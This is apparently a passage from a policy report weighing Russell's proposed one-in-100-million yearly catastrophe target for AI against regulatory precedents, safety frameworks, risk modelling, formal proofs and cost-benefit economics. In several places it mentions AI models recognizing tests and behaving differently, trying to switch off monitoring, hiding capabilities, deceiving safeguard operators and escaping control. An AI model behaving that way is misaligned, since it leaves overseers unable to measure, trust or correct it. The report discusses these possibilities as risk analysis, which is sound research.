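Exhaust is easy to measure. An engineer can run a car on a test stand and read off the grams per mile, so General Motors knew that two of its cars had nearly passed and could see which changes helped. Under the Delaney Clause, a food with 99% less of a carcinogenic additive was still illegal. Russell's target is more like the exhaust limit in principle, since a developer that halves the risk is nearer to meeting it. But no instrument measures the yearly chance of catastrophe, so the developer could not tell that it had halved the risk. The required cut is also far greater, since going from 1% a year to one in 100 million means reducing the risk by 99.9999%.

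A law could instead limit something that testers can count, such as how often a model tries to switch off its monitoring in a set of trials. Developers would then have something to improve, but they might improve only the test result. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, and they can behave differently in tests without anyone programming them to.

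Carmakers also knew roughly what they had to build. Inventors had made catalytic converters in the 1950s, and the remaining work was to get the lead out of gasoline, make the catalyst last and manufacture it in bulk. The D.C. Circuit let the EPA count on future progress partly because it would come from improving an existing device. By contrast, dye makers could not stop Orange No. 17 from causing cancer without turning it into a different dye. AI developers are better placed than the dye makers because they can change their models, but they have no prototype that meets the target and only needs to become cheaper and more durable. They still need basic research, which a deadline encourages much less than it does engineering.

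How much a ban would hurt depended on whether people had substitutes. Cosmetics companies had other dyes, so losing two was a nuisance, while Americans who wanted an artificial sweetener in 1977 had only saccharin. Car buyers would have had some choice even if the catalytic converter failed, because Honda and the maker of Mazda had engines that met the limits without one, though not enough of them to supply the country. If a catastrophe target applied only to models more powerful than today's, people could keep using the ones they have. Missing the benefits the next models might have brought would be a real loss, but easier to bear than losing AI altogether.

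The movable deadline is much harder to apply to AI. Each extra year for the carmakers meant somewhat dirtier air, and the temporary limits reduced even that. If advanced AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, ten one-year extensions would add up to a risk of almost 10%. The judges' method of comparing mistakes therefore gives a different answer for AI. People could lift a needless halt once they discovered the mistake but could not reverse an extinction. Allen's argument failed for car exhaust but is strong for AI, although it depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

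Congress was never going to shut down the car industry, and the companies knew it. The law still worked, partly because the first delay lasted only a year and came with temporary limits about half as high as the old ones. A company that had done nothing could not have sold its 1975 models. Later postponements left the temporary limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide unchanged for several years, but Congress kept the final limits for both in the law. When the Delaney Clause threatened something millions of people wanted, Congress suspended it within nine months. Legislators would probably face similar pressure if a safety target stopped the leading AI companies, and the easiest response would be to loosen the number. A looser exhaust limit still made the air cleaner, but a catastrophe target loose enough for today's developers to meet would permit the systems it was supposed to stop and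 penalize any company that had spent money on a safer design.

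## What AI developers can show today

AI developers can test what a model is able to do, but they have no equivalent of the carmakers' test stand, because nobody knows how to turn the results into a yearly chance of catastrophe. Whether Russell's target would halt them for a few years or for good depends on whether researchers can learn to do this. Some researchers are trying to estimate the risk step by step, using test results and expert judgment, while others want to rely on mathematical proof.

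### Capability thresholds

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish policies for managing catastrophic risks, and twelve have done so. Most of these policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company might have to guard the model better against theft and block dangerous requests.

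Some thresholds are quite specific. A model crosses OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. An outsider with the right data could check that. But the threshold includes no estimate of how likely a catastrophe becomes once a model crosses it, or of how much the safeguards would reduce the risk.

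Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives the results for five of the companies. Its last row shows what a company would score if, on each criterion, it copied whichever of the twelve policies scored highest.

| Company | Overall score | Score for analyzing and evaluating risk |
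|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 17% |
| Best practices combined | 54% | 39% |

None of the companies stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A numerical safety target also needs a probability of harm at which the company would stop, and neither company gives one. The companies also set no numerical requirements for their safeguards, such as a limit on how often users may get around them.

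Some policies measure a model's risk against what is already available. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Meta's promise to stop development covers only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This approach makes some sense for a company acting alone, because withholding a model protects nobody if criminals can use another one just as good. But Russell's target applies to the total risk, which can keep rising even while every company truthfully says that its next model adds little to the danger the others have created.

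The scores have limits as evidence. The evaluators work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of risk management. SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The evaluators judged what companies had written, so a company that is careful in practice but vague on paper would score badly. They call their criteria aspirational. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the scoring ended.

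The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, drew on wider evidence, including research papers, test results and a survey of the companies. Its reviewers gave Anthropic the best overall grade, a C+. For assessing risks, they gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+. For "existential safety," which covers plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies got an F. By these grades, the leading companies are better at testing today's models than at explaining how they would control stronger ones. Some reviewers doubted that reading a model's internal workings or its written reasoning would be enough, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

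Companies could close some of these gaps now. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems that need new science from those that arise because companies don't follow practices experts already agree on. A company could immediately publish the probability of catastrophe it is willing to accept, but it could not yet measure whether its models stay below that probability.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also mention safety cases in their policies. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and Britain's nuclear industry has used them since 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers use the term but have adopted little of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly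 propose to write one after training a model, to justify releasing it. As Feakins and colleagues point out, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and a few test flights without a crash would not show that it is safe.

They warn that a safety case written too late can become "paper safety," a document that merely justifies a decision already made. Some critics expect regulators to accept such documents under Russell's rule. Starting earlier would help, because developers would have to explain how each training choice reduces a particular danger. But developers often don't know what effect a training choice will have until they test the finished model, so starting earlier would not by itself give them the probability that a numerical target requires.

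### Estimating risk one step at a time

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues object that capability thresholds measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. They calculate the risk by multiplying the frequency of harmful attempts, their probability of success, and the damage they do. Nuclear engineers use event trees in much the same way.

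*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a gang of about ten criminals attacks a business with 75 to 250 employees. The gang breaks in through software that the business has not updated, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. The table shows estimates for gangs that use little or no AI. "Low" and "high" are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so the researchers think there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between them.

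| Quantity or step | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Find the important files and machines | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
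| Stay in contact with the malicious code | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Send the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the originals | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Get the victim to pay | 15% | 30% | 50% |

Each percentage is the chance that the gang completes a step if it has completed the steps before it. The gang needs all of them, so the chance that an attack ends in a payment is the product of the ten percentages:

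0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.019

Ten gangs making 200 attacks each would therefore collect about 38 ransoms a year. Multiplying that number by the average damage per attack gives the yearly cost.

Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their uncertainty. The gangs would collect one ransom in about 80 years if every low estimate were correct, and about 4,300 a year if every high estimate were. These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because twelve separate estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The researchers instead have a computer draw random values from each range many thousands of times and look at the spread of the results. A rough calculation suggests that if the errors are independent, the high end of this spread would still be more than 100 times the low end.

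Many of the inputs combine several guesses. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out ransomware attacks, and that roughly 200 of them are gangs of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of those gangs attack businesses of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through flawed software, which leaves about ten gangs. They had little information about failed attacks, because victims seldom report them and criminals don't publish them.

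To estimate what AI changes, Murray and colleagues then asked nine cybersecurity experts to revise the numbers as if the gangs had an AI model that could solve particular hacking problems from standard tests. Suppose AI raised the chance of breaking in from 60% to 75% and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 65%, and doubled the number of gangs. These changes multiply, so the gangs would collect more than three times as many ransoms. An earlier exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used the same approach with only three probabilities.

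The experts agreed fairly well about probabilities but much less about quantities, such as the number of gangs. One expert's figure for gangs with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the starting value. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had a language model play five experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware case, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

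In the models, the AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They argue that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is a fair claim for this kind of model. A security specialist who thinks the 50% estimate for running malicious code is too high can say so and recalculate the result.

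An uncertain estimate can also be enough to show that a system fails a target. If the estimated risk were 1% a year, the true risk would exceed Russell's limit even if the estimate were a thousand times too high. Showing that a system meets the target is much harder, because even the highest plausible estimate has to be below the limit.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

The risk from ransomware is relatively easy to estimate because criminals have attacked thousands of businesses, security companies count many of the attacks, and specialists have a standard list of the steps involved. No such record exists for an AI system that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. Even for biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks at least puts an upper limit on the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues designed their method to cover loss of control as well, but have tested it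 thoroughly only on cyberattacks.

It is also unclear which steps to multiply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list what researchers would have to work out first. It explains that the methods used for reactors rely on engineers being able to identify most of the ways a machine might fail. A general-purpose AI system works in too many settings for that, and its mistakes can look like correct answers.

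A ransomware attack fails if any one of its steps fails, so each good defense lowers the risk. But a capable AI system might look for a way around an obstacle, and an analyst estimating the risk would have to think of those ways too. If there were ten independent ways to escape, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be almost 10%. An eleventh way that nobody had thought of would add an unknown amount.

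Safeguards against an AI system may also fail together, like reactor pumps that share a power supply, because a system that can deceive the people running one safeguard could probably deceive those running the others. The test results that go into the risk model would also be misleading if the system hid what it could do.

Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on the best available method. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models nevertheless calls for "state of the art" methods, without defining them. According to Stelling and colleagues' scoring, Google DeepMind's policy set no acceptable level of risk for AI that works against its operators, on the grounds that its thresholds for this danger were still "exploratory."

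### Whether governments should use these probabilities

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on any existing estimate of extinction risk. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but in their view no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. Astronomers have never seen a huge asteroid hit, but they can estimate the risk by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small impacts. Nobody has a theory that would allow a similar extrapolation for AI. Forecasters have to rely on their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers."

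In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, AI experts and people with good forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the forecasters' was 0.38%. Even among the AI experts, a quarter put the chance at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

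A good forecasting record does not show whose estimate to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never gives a forecast below 1%. By one common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse than one without the habit. So nobody could tell from a forecaster's record whether "1%" should have been "one in a million." Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, which a guess does not provide.

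This objection is strong against a law that relies on somebody's estimate of 10%, but weaker against Russell's rule, which requires the developer to supply the number. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, no developer can show that it is below one in 100 million a year. The median estimate from the tournament's more skeptical group still works out at almost 5,000 times that limit. Anyone who believes that AI would meet the target for the rest of the century has to put the chance of extinction by 2100 below about one in 1.3 million, and doubts about the high estimates don't support one that low. The remaining disagreement is over the burden of proof, which Narayanan and Kapoor place on a government that wants to restrict AI and Russell places on the company that wants to build it.

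Professional forecasters reply that anyone who calls a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, but a vaguer one that is harder to check. Numbers also make it easier to see opinion change as evidence arrives. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. By February 11, they had raised it to 70%, while some commentators were still saying there would be no invasion. Russia invaded 13 days later. This is a good reason to ask forecasters about AI, especially about warning signs that would appear within a few years. But a record of forecasting wars cannot show that forecasters can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in 100 million.

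Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

In the ransomware example, suppose people decided that a new model must not add more than ten successful attacks a year to the existing 38. By the calculation above, a model that raised the chance of breaking in from 60% to 75% would add almost ten. Experts would then have to judge which hacking problems a model could solve if it could give attackers that much help. The company would set its threshold at the ability to solve those problems and test each new model on them. Outsiders with access to the model could repeat the test, although they could not directly measure the number of extra attacks.

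This compromise has a clear advantage over current practice, because a company would have to explain why it set the threshold where it did. Koessler and her co-authors think that regulators should eventually decide how much risk is acceptable, and that risk estimates should affect decisions more directly if they become reliable. But the threshold would be only as good as the estimate it was based on. A model that stayed below it would have passed a sensible test, but its developer still could not claim to have shown that the risk was below the limit. The compromise avoids a de facto ban by dropping that part of Russell's demand.

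### Proving that a system is safe

Expert judgment is unlikely ever to support a figure as small as one in 100 million. A mathematical proof might, because it covers every case, including those no tester would think of. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Russell and Tegmark, sets out what such a proof would require. The developer needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then checks a proof that the system will satisfy the specification if the world model is correct.

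Suppose an AI system controls the valve that fills a 100-liter tank. In the world model, at most 5 liters flow in per minute and the valve takes up to 2 minutes to close. The specification is that the tank must never overflow. A simple program reads the level every minute and closes the valve once the reading is 85 liters or more, whatever the AI system commands. The level was below 85 liters a minute earlier, so it is now below 90, and at most 10 more liters can flow in before the valve closes. The tank therefore never overflows, and the proof holds no matter how the AI system works or how capable it is.

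The proof fails if the valve sticks. Engineers can add this failure to the world model, and if they know the valve sticks once in a million uses, the guarantee becomes a probability. In principle, this is the kind of number Russell wants.

Researchers have also proved narrow facts about neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied an experimental system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks with 300 artificial neurons each. For most of these networks, they proved that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network will never advise that the way is clear. Trial flights could not have shown this, because they could not cover the practically unlimited number of possible situations.

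The proof is possible because each neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. For any given choice of which neurons pass on their inputs, the network only adds and multiplies, so a computer can check a whole range of situations together. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the program has to rule out huge numbers of them at a time. Large language models have millions of neurons. A worse problem is that nobody knows how to express "this answer will not help to cause a catastrophe" as a mathematical condition on a piece of text. In the drone system, "the way is clear" is one of only five possible outputs.

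Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that the physical world is the main obstacle to proving AI safe. A proof is about symbols, so it protects people only as far as the symbols match the world. To prove that a machine for making DNA could never produce anything harmful, somebody would have to predict what every possible sequence does inside the human body, and biologists cannot yet fully simulate even one human cell. Dickson adds that a prediction also needs accurate data about starting conditions, which nobody could collect for a city or an economy. A proof about one machine applies to another only if somebody has inspected the second and confirmed that it matches the description used in the proof.

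Supporters of the approach reply that the world model does not have to be complete if it errs on the side of caution. The proof about the tank uses the greatest possible flow, so it does not need to predict the actual flow. Similarly, a DNA machine could make only sequences on an approved list, so nobody would have to predict what unlisted sequences do. Sensors can also check whether the model's assumptions hold and switch to a simpler backup system if they do not. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the first uses to be in limited settings where good models are possible.

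These replies are convincing for an AI system with a limited job, such as running a chemical plant. They are much less convincing for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because the world model would have to cover what people might do after reading its answers. The total risk should also include the chance that the world model omits something important, calculated with the formula that Ord and his colleagues applied to colliders. No proof can show that this chance is below one in 100 million, because a proof assumes the model is correct.

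Writing the proofs, at least, has become much easier. In 2009 an Australian team finished proving that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification says. The proof took roughly 20 person-years. In July 2025 an AI system from Harmonic solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems with computer-checkable proofs. That September, Math Inc. announced that its AI had taken three weeks to write a checkable proof of a strong version of the prime number theorem, a project that mathematicians had been working on for about 18 months. AI has since solved open research problems.

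The AI that writes such a proof does not have to be trustworthy, because a small and well-understood program checks every step. This suggests a way to use powerful AI without first proving that the AI is safe. People could ask it for software and a proof that the software meets their specification, then run the software only if the proof passes the check. They would still need to stop the AI from doing harm in other ways, such as persuading somebody to skip the check.

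No known theorem makes it impossible to show that an AI system meets a numerical safety target. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, shows that no single method can determine for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers can choose to build programs they know how to verify, as the seL4 team did with its operating system kernel.

Even if proofs become easy to produce, developers still need a specification and a world model, and errors in these are harder to catch than errors in a proof. A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but only people can decide whether the specification describes what they want and whether the model leaves out a danger. AI could help write both, but if it produced a specification thousands of pages long, someone would have to read it closely enough to notice a missing condition or else trust the AI that wrote it.

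## Setting the acceptable risk by costs and benefits

Some critics would object to Russell's target even if a developer could show that its AI met it. Russell reached the number by comparing extinction with a nuclear meltdown, and he left out the people who will die waiting for cures that AI might find. Economists studying the drug lag counted similar losses. For AI, such calculations put the acceptable risk anywhere from one in a trillion a year to more than 90% in a single gamble, depending on whose lives are counted and how AI is assumed to benefit them. These figures follow from the assumptions and don't measure the actual risk.

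### Limits that count only deaths

Russell's target allows an average of 82 deaths a year among the 8.2 billion people now alive, although almost every year would have none.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. For an accident that kills 50, this works out at an average of one death per century. An accident that killed everyone alive would kill 164 million times as many people, so a proportional limit would allow it once in 820 billion years. That is roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance per year, about 8,000 times stricter than Russell's target. Kent's limit for colliders was about a thousand times stricter again.

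HSE never meant its limit to apply this broadly. It based the figure on the risk from a group of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which government ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not suit even the risk of a dam bursting or a crush in a sports stadium.

HSE's limits on the risk to each person, which match those for British nuclear sites, lead to the opposite conclusion. AI that just met Russell's target would add one in 100 million to each person's yearly risk, a hundredth of the one in a million that HSE considers very low. The two kinds of limit give different results because advanced AI could endanger everyone at once, while a chemical plant endangers its neighbors. HSE says its individual limits "rarely bite" because public concern about an activity often matters more.

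Neither limit involves weighing costs against benefits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, tells operators to reduce an intolerable risk "almost irrespective of cost." But HSE also points out that the risk of death from electricity is about one in a million a year, and that electricity saves many more lives than it takes. People who expect AI to do the same want a limit based partly on the lives AI would save.

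### How much risk extra income is worth

The Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out such a limit in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines an AI that makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with the usual 2%, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He calls the 1% figure "completely made up" and asks how many years people should run the AI.

The values that American officials place on a life imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by 10% in every later year. It also brings a 1% chance of losing those years, each worth six times a year's consumption, so the expected loss for each later year is 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is larger than the loss, so people should go ahead. If the risk were 2% a year, the expected loss would be 12%,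 and they should switch the AI off at once.

At a risk of 1%, people should eventually stop too, because money matters less to them as they get richer and staying alive matters more. Jones's rule is to stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption c, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10, so people should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

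How soon they get there depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, so well-being can rise without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for an average American today. If γ is 3, each doubling adds a quarter as much as the one before, and wealth can add at most a twelfth.

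| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With γ at 2, for example, v(c) is 7c − 1, which equals 10 when consumption is 11/7 (about 1.57) times today's level. With γ at 1, people would accept a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. Most economists use values of γ above 1, and Jones finds the lower values unappealing because they would justify almost any risk of extinction for a large enough increase in wealth.

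### If AI lengthens life

Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. If people survive it, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, and AI may also halve the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. Its last two columns are for the case where AI immediately makes everyone infinitely rich.

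| γ | Faster growth | Faster growth, longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it by a factor of 6 to 14. A simplified calculation shows why. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, and a 1% death rate brings the total to 2%, so the years ahead are worth 1/0.02 = 50 of today's. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. People should therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/67, or 25%, for the longer life alone. Jones (2025) explained in lecture slides that a person dies either of cancer or of AI, and that only the total risk matters.

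Russell's limit adds up to about one in a million over a century. The lowest figure in the table, 1.9%, is 19,000 times higher. If Jones is even roughly right, Russell's target could make people give up a very large benefit to remove a very small risk.

But the table does not clearly support the AI companies. The executives estimate the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, which is too high to accept for faster growth alone if γ is 2 or 3. Such a risk becomes acceptable only if AI also lengthens life enormously, which no AI has yet done.

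Jones also compares developing AI now with never developing it. A patient who would accept a 25% risk of dying in surgery if the only alternative were no surgery would still wait a month for a surgeon who could reduce the risk to 2%. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while researchers can still make it safer.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much it is worth paying to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average annual output per person of about $85,000.

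In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction over the next decade. Spending could lower that risk to 0.5% at best, and spending a whole year's output would lower it to 0.75%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, or about $13,000 a year for each American. That figure counts only people already alive. Counting one future generation of the same size raises it to 29.5%.

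Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero because the risk was small or hard to reduce. In the main example, it would also fall to zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

Jones concludes that society is probably spending far too little on AI safety, but his calculation does not support Russell's number. The best policy in his main example leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction over the decade, about 67,000 times what Russell would allow. Much of that gap comes from his assumption that half of the risk would remain however much was spent. If research could remove all of the risk cheaply, the best policy would leave much less of it.

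### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped start the debate about extinction from AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people alive today would gain from developing superintelligent AI fairly soon, even at a high risk. He compares their situation to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition considering dangerous surgery, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent AI might cure most of what kills them.

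In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

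Bostrom does not recommend a gamble at 97%. He notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. The model also ignores the possibility of waiting until AI is safer, so he adds a second one in which the risk falls every year. Waiting then makes the launch safer for the people who survive the wait, but others die in the meantime. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows that people should launch when the risk has fallen to

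(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the speed at which the risk falls (0.69 if it halves every year).

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 2.5%, which is one divided by 40 years. This overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. That is 0.76% of those alive, a lower rate than Bostrom's because most people are far from old age. The table shows the best level of risk at which to launch for both death rates, and how long it would take to reduce the risk from 20% to one in 100 million.

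| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at this risk (2.5% die a year) | Launch at this risk (0.76% die a year) | Years from 20% to 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 6% | 160 |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 24 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7 |

The lower death rate makes the acceptable risk about three times smaller, but that risk is still far above Russell's limit. At Bostrom's death rate, about 45% of the people now alive would die during the 24-year wait in the second row. If only the lives of people now alive matter, and AI would end aging, waiting to meet Russell's target would do more harm than good.

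The results are also sensitive to less dramatic assumptions. Suppose the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress. The best choice in Bostrom's model is then to launch immediately, but if people value each future year 3% less than the year before, the best choice is never to launch.

He advises developing the technology quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before fully releasing it. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. This advice differs from Russell's mainly in timing, since Russell worries that a system capable of escaping could do so while researchers are studying it.

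### What a delay buys

The value of waiting depends on how much research can reduce the risk from AI in the meantime. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines a regulator who promises that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed about 1% a month, and that development will finish no more than a year late so that a rival country cannot take the lead. In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe.

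Without further safety research, the final system's risk would be 57 times the monthly limit. If the developer devoted all its computers to safety, it could halve the risk every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17 months to comply. It has 30 months in total and also has to build the system in that time. Gan calculates that the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured how productive such research is, and the scenario's figures come from forecasters' judgments.

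A risk of 1% a month is about 11% a year, which is about 11 million times Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year. If each further halving of the risk took the same 2.9 months, which is optimistic, the developer would need about seven years of safety research to reach that limit.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom's paper considers only the interests of people already alive. He leaves future generations for later work, although his earlier papers emphasized them. In 2003 he argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely, because a technology's benefits can still arrive after a delay but not after extinction. But people who die during the delay never receive those benefits, so the argument is much stronger if future people count.

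*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. If advanced AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, and every life counts equally, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 62 million divided by the number of lives at stake. This threshold is much lower if future people are counted. The table gives the threshold under different assumptions.

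| Whose lives count, and what AI would do | Reduction in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Living people only; AI would prevent every death | 1 in 130 |
| Living people only; AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 1 in 1,300 |
| Future people too; AI would prevent every death | 1 in 160 million |
| Future people too; AI would also remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 1 in 1,000 |

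Counting future people changes the acceptable risk by a factor of about a million, whereas raising γ from about 1 to 3 in Jones's model changes it by a factor of 18. The third row is close to Russell's one in 100 million. He derived his number differently, so the match is a coincidence, but it shows that somebody who gives future people full weight can defend a target of that size.

As the last row shows, the defense is fragile, because if AI would protect people from engineered diseases or nuclear war, delay endangers future generations too. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of AI against such background risks and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole.

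Concern for future people can even be a reason to accept more risk. If AI makes people infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's model from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%, because every later generation gets the longer lives. But Jones assumes that a society that refuses the risk never gets those longer lives. If it could get them after a few decades of safety research, later generations would lose almost nothing from the delay.

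How much we would lose under Russell's target therefore depends heavily on whether the halt would end. If developers could meet the target after 20 years of research, the benefits of AI would be delayed, but if they could never show they had met it, we would never get those benefits. Bostrom fears that a short pause could become what he calls a "permaban." He thinks a rule that allowed AI once it met safety standards might in theory be better than an outright ban, but he doubts that regulators could specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

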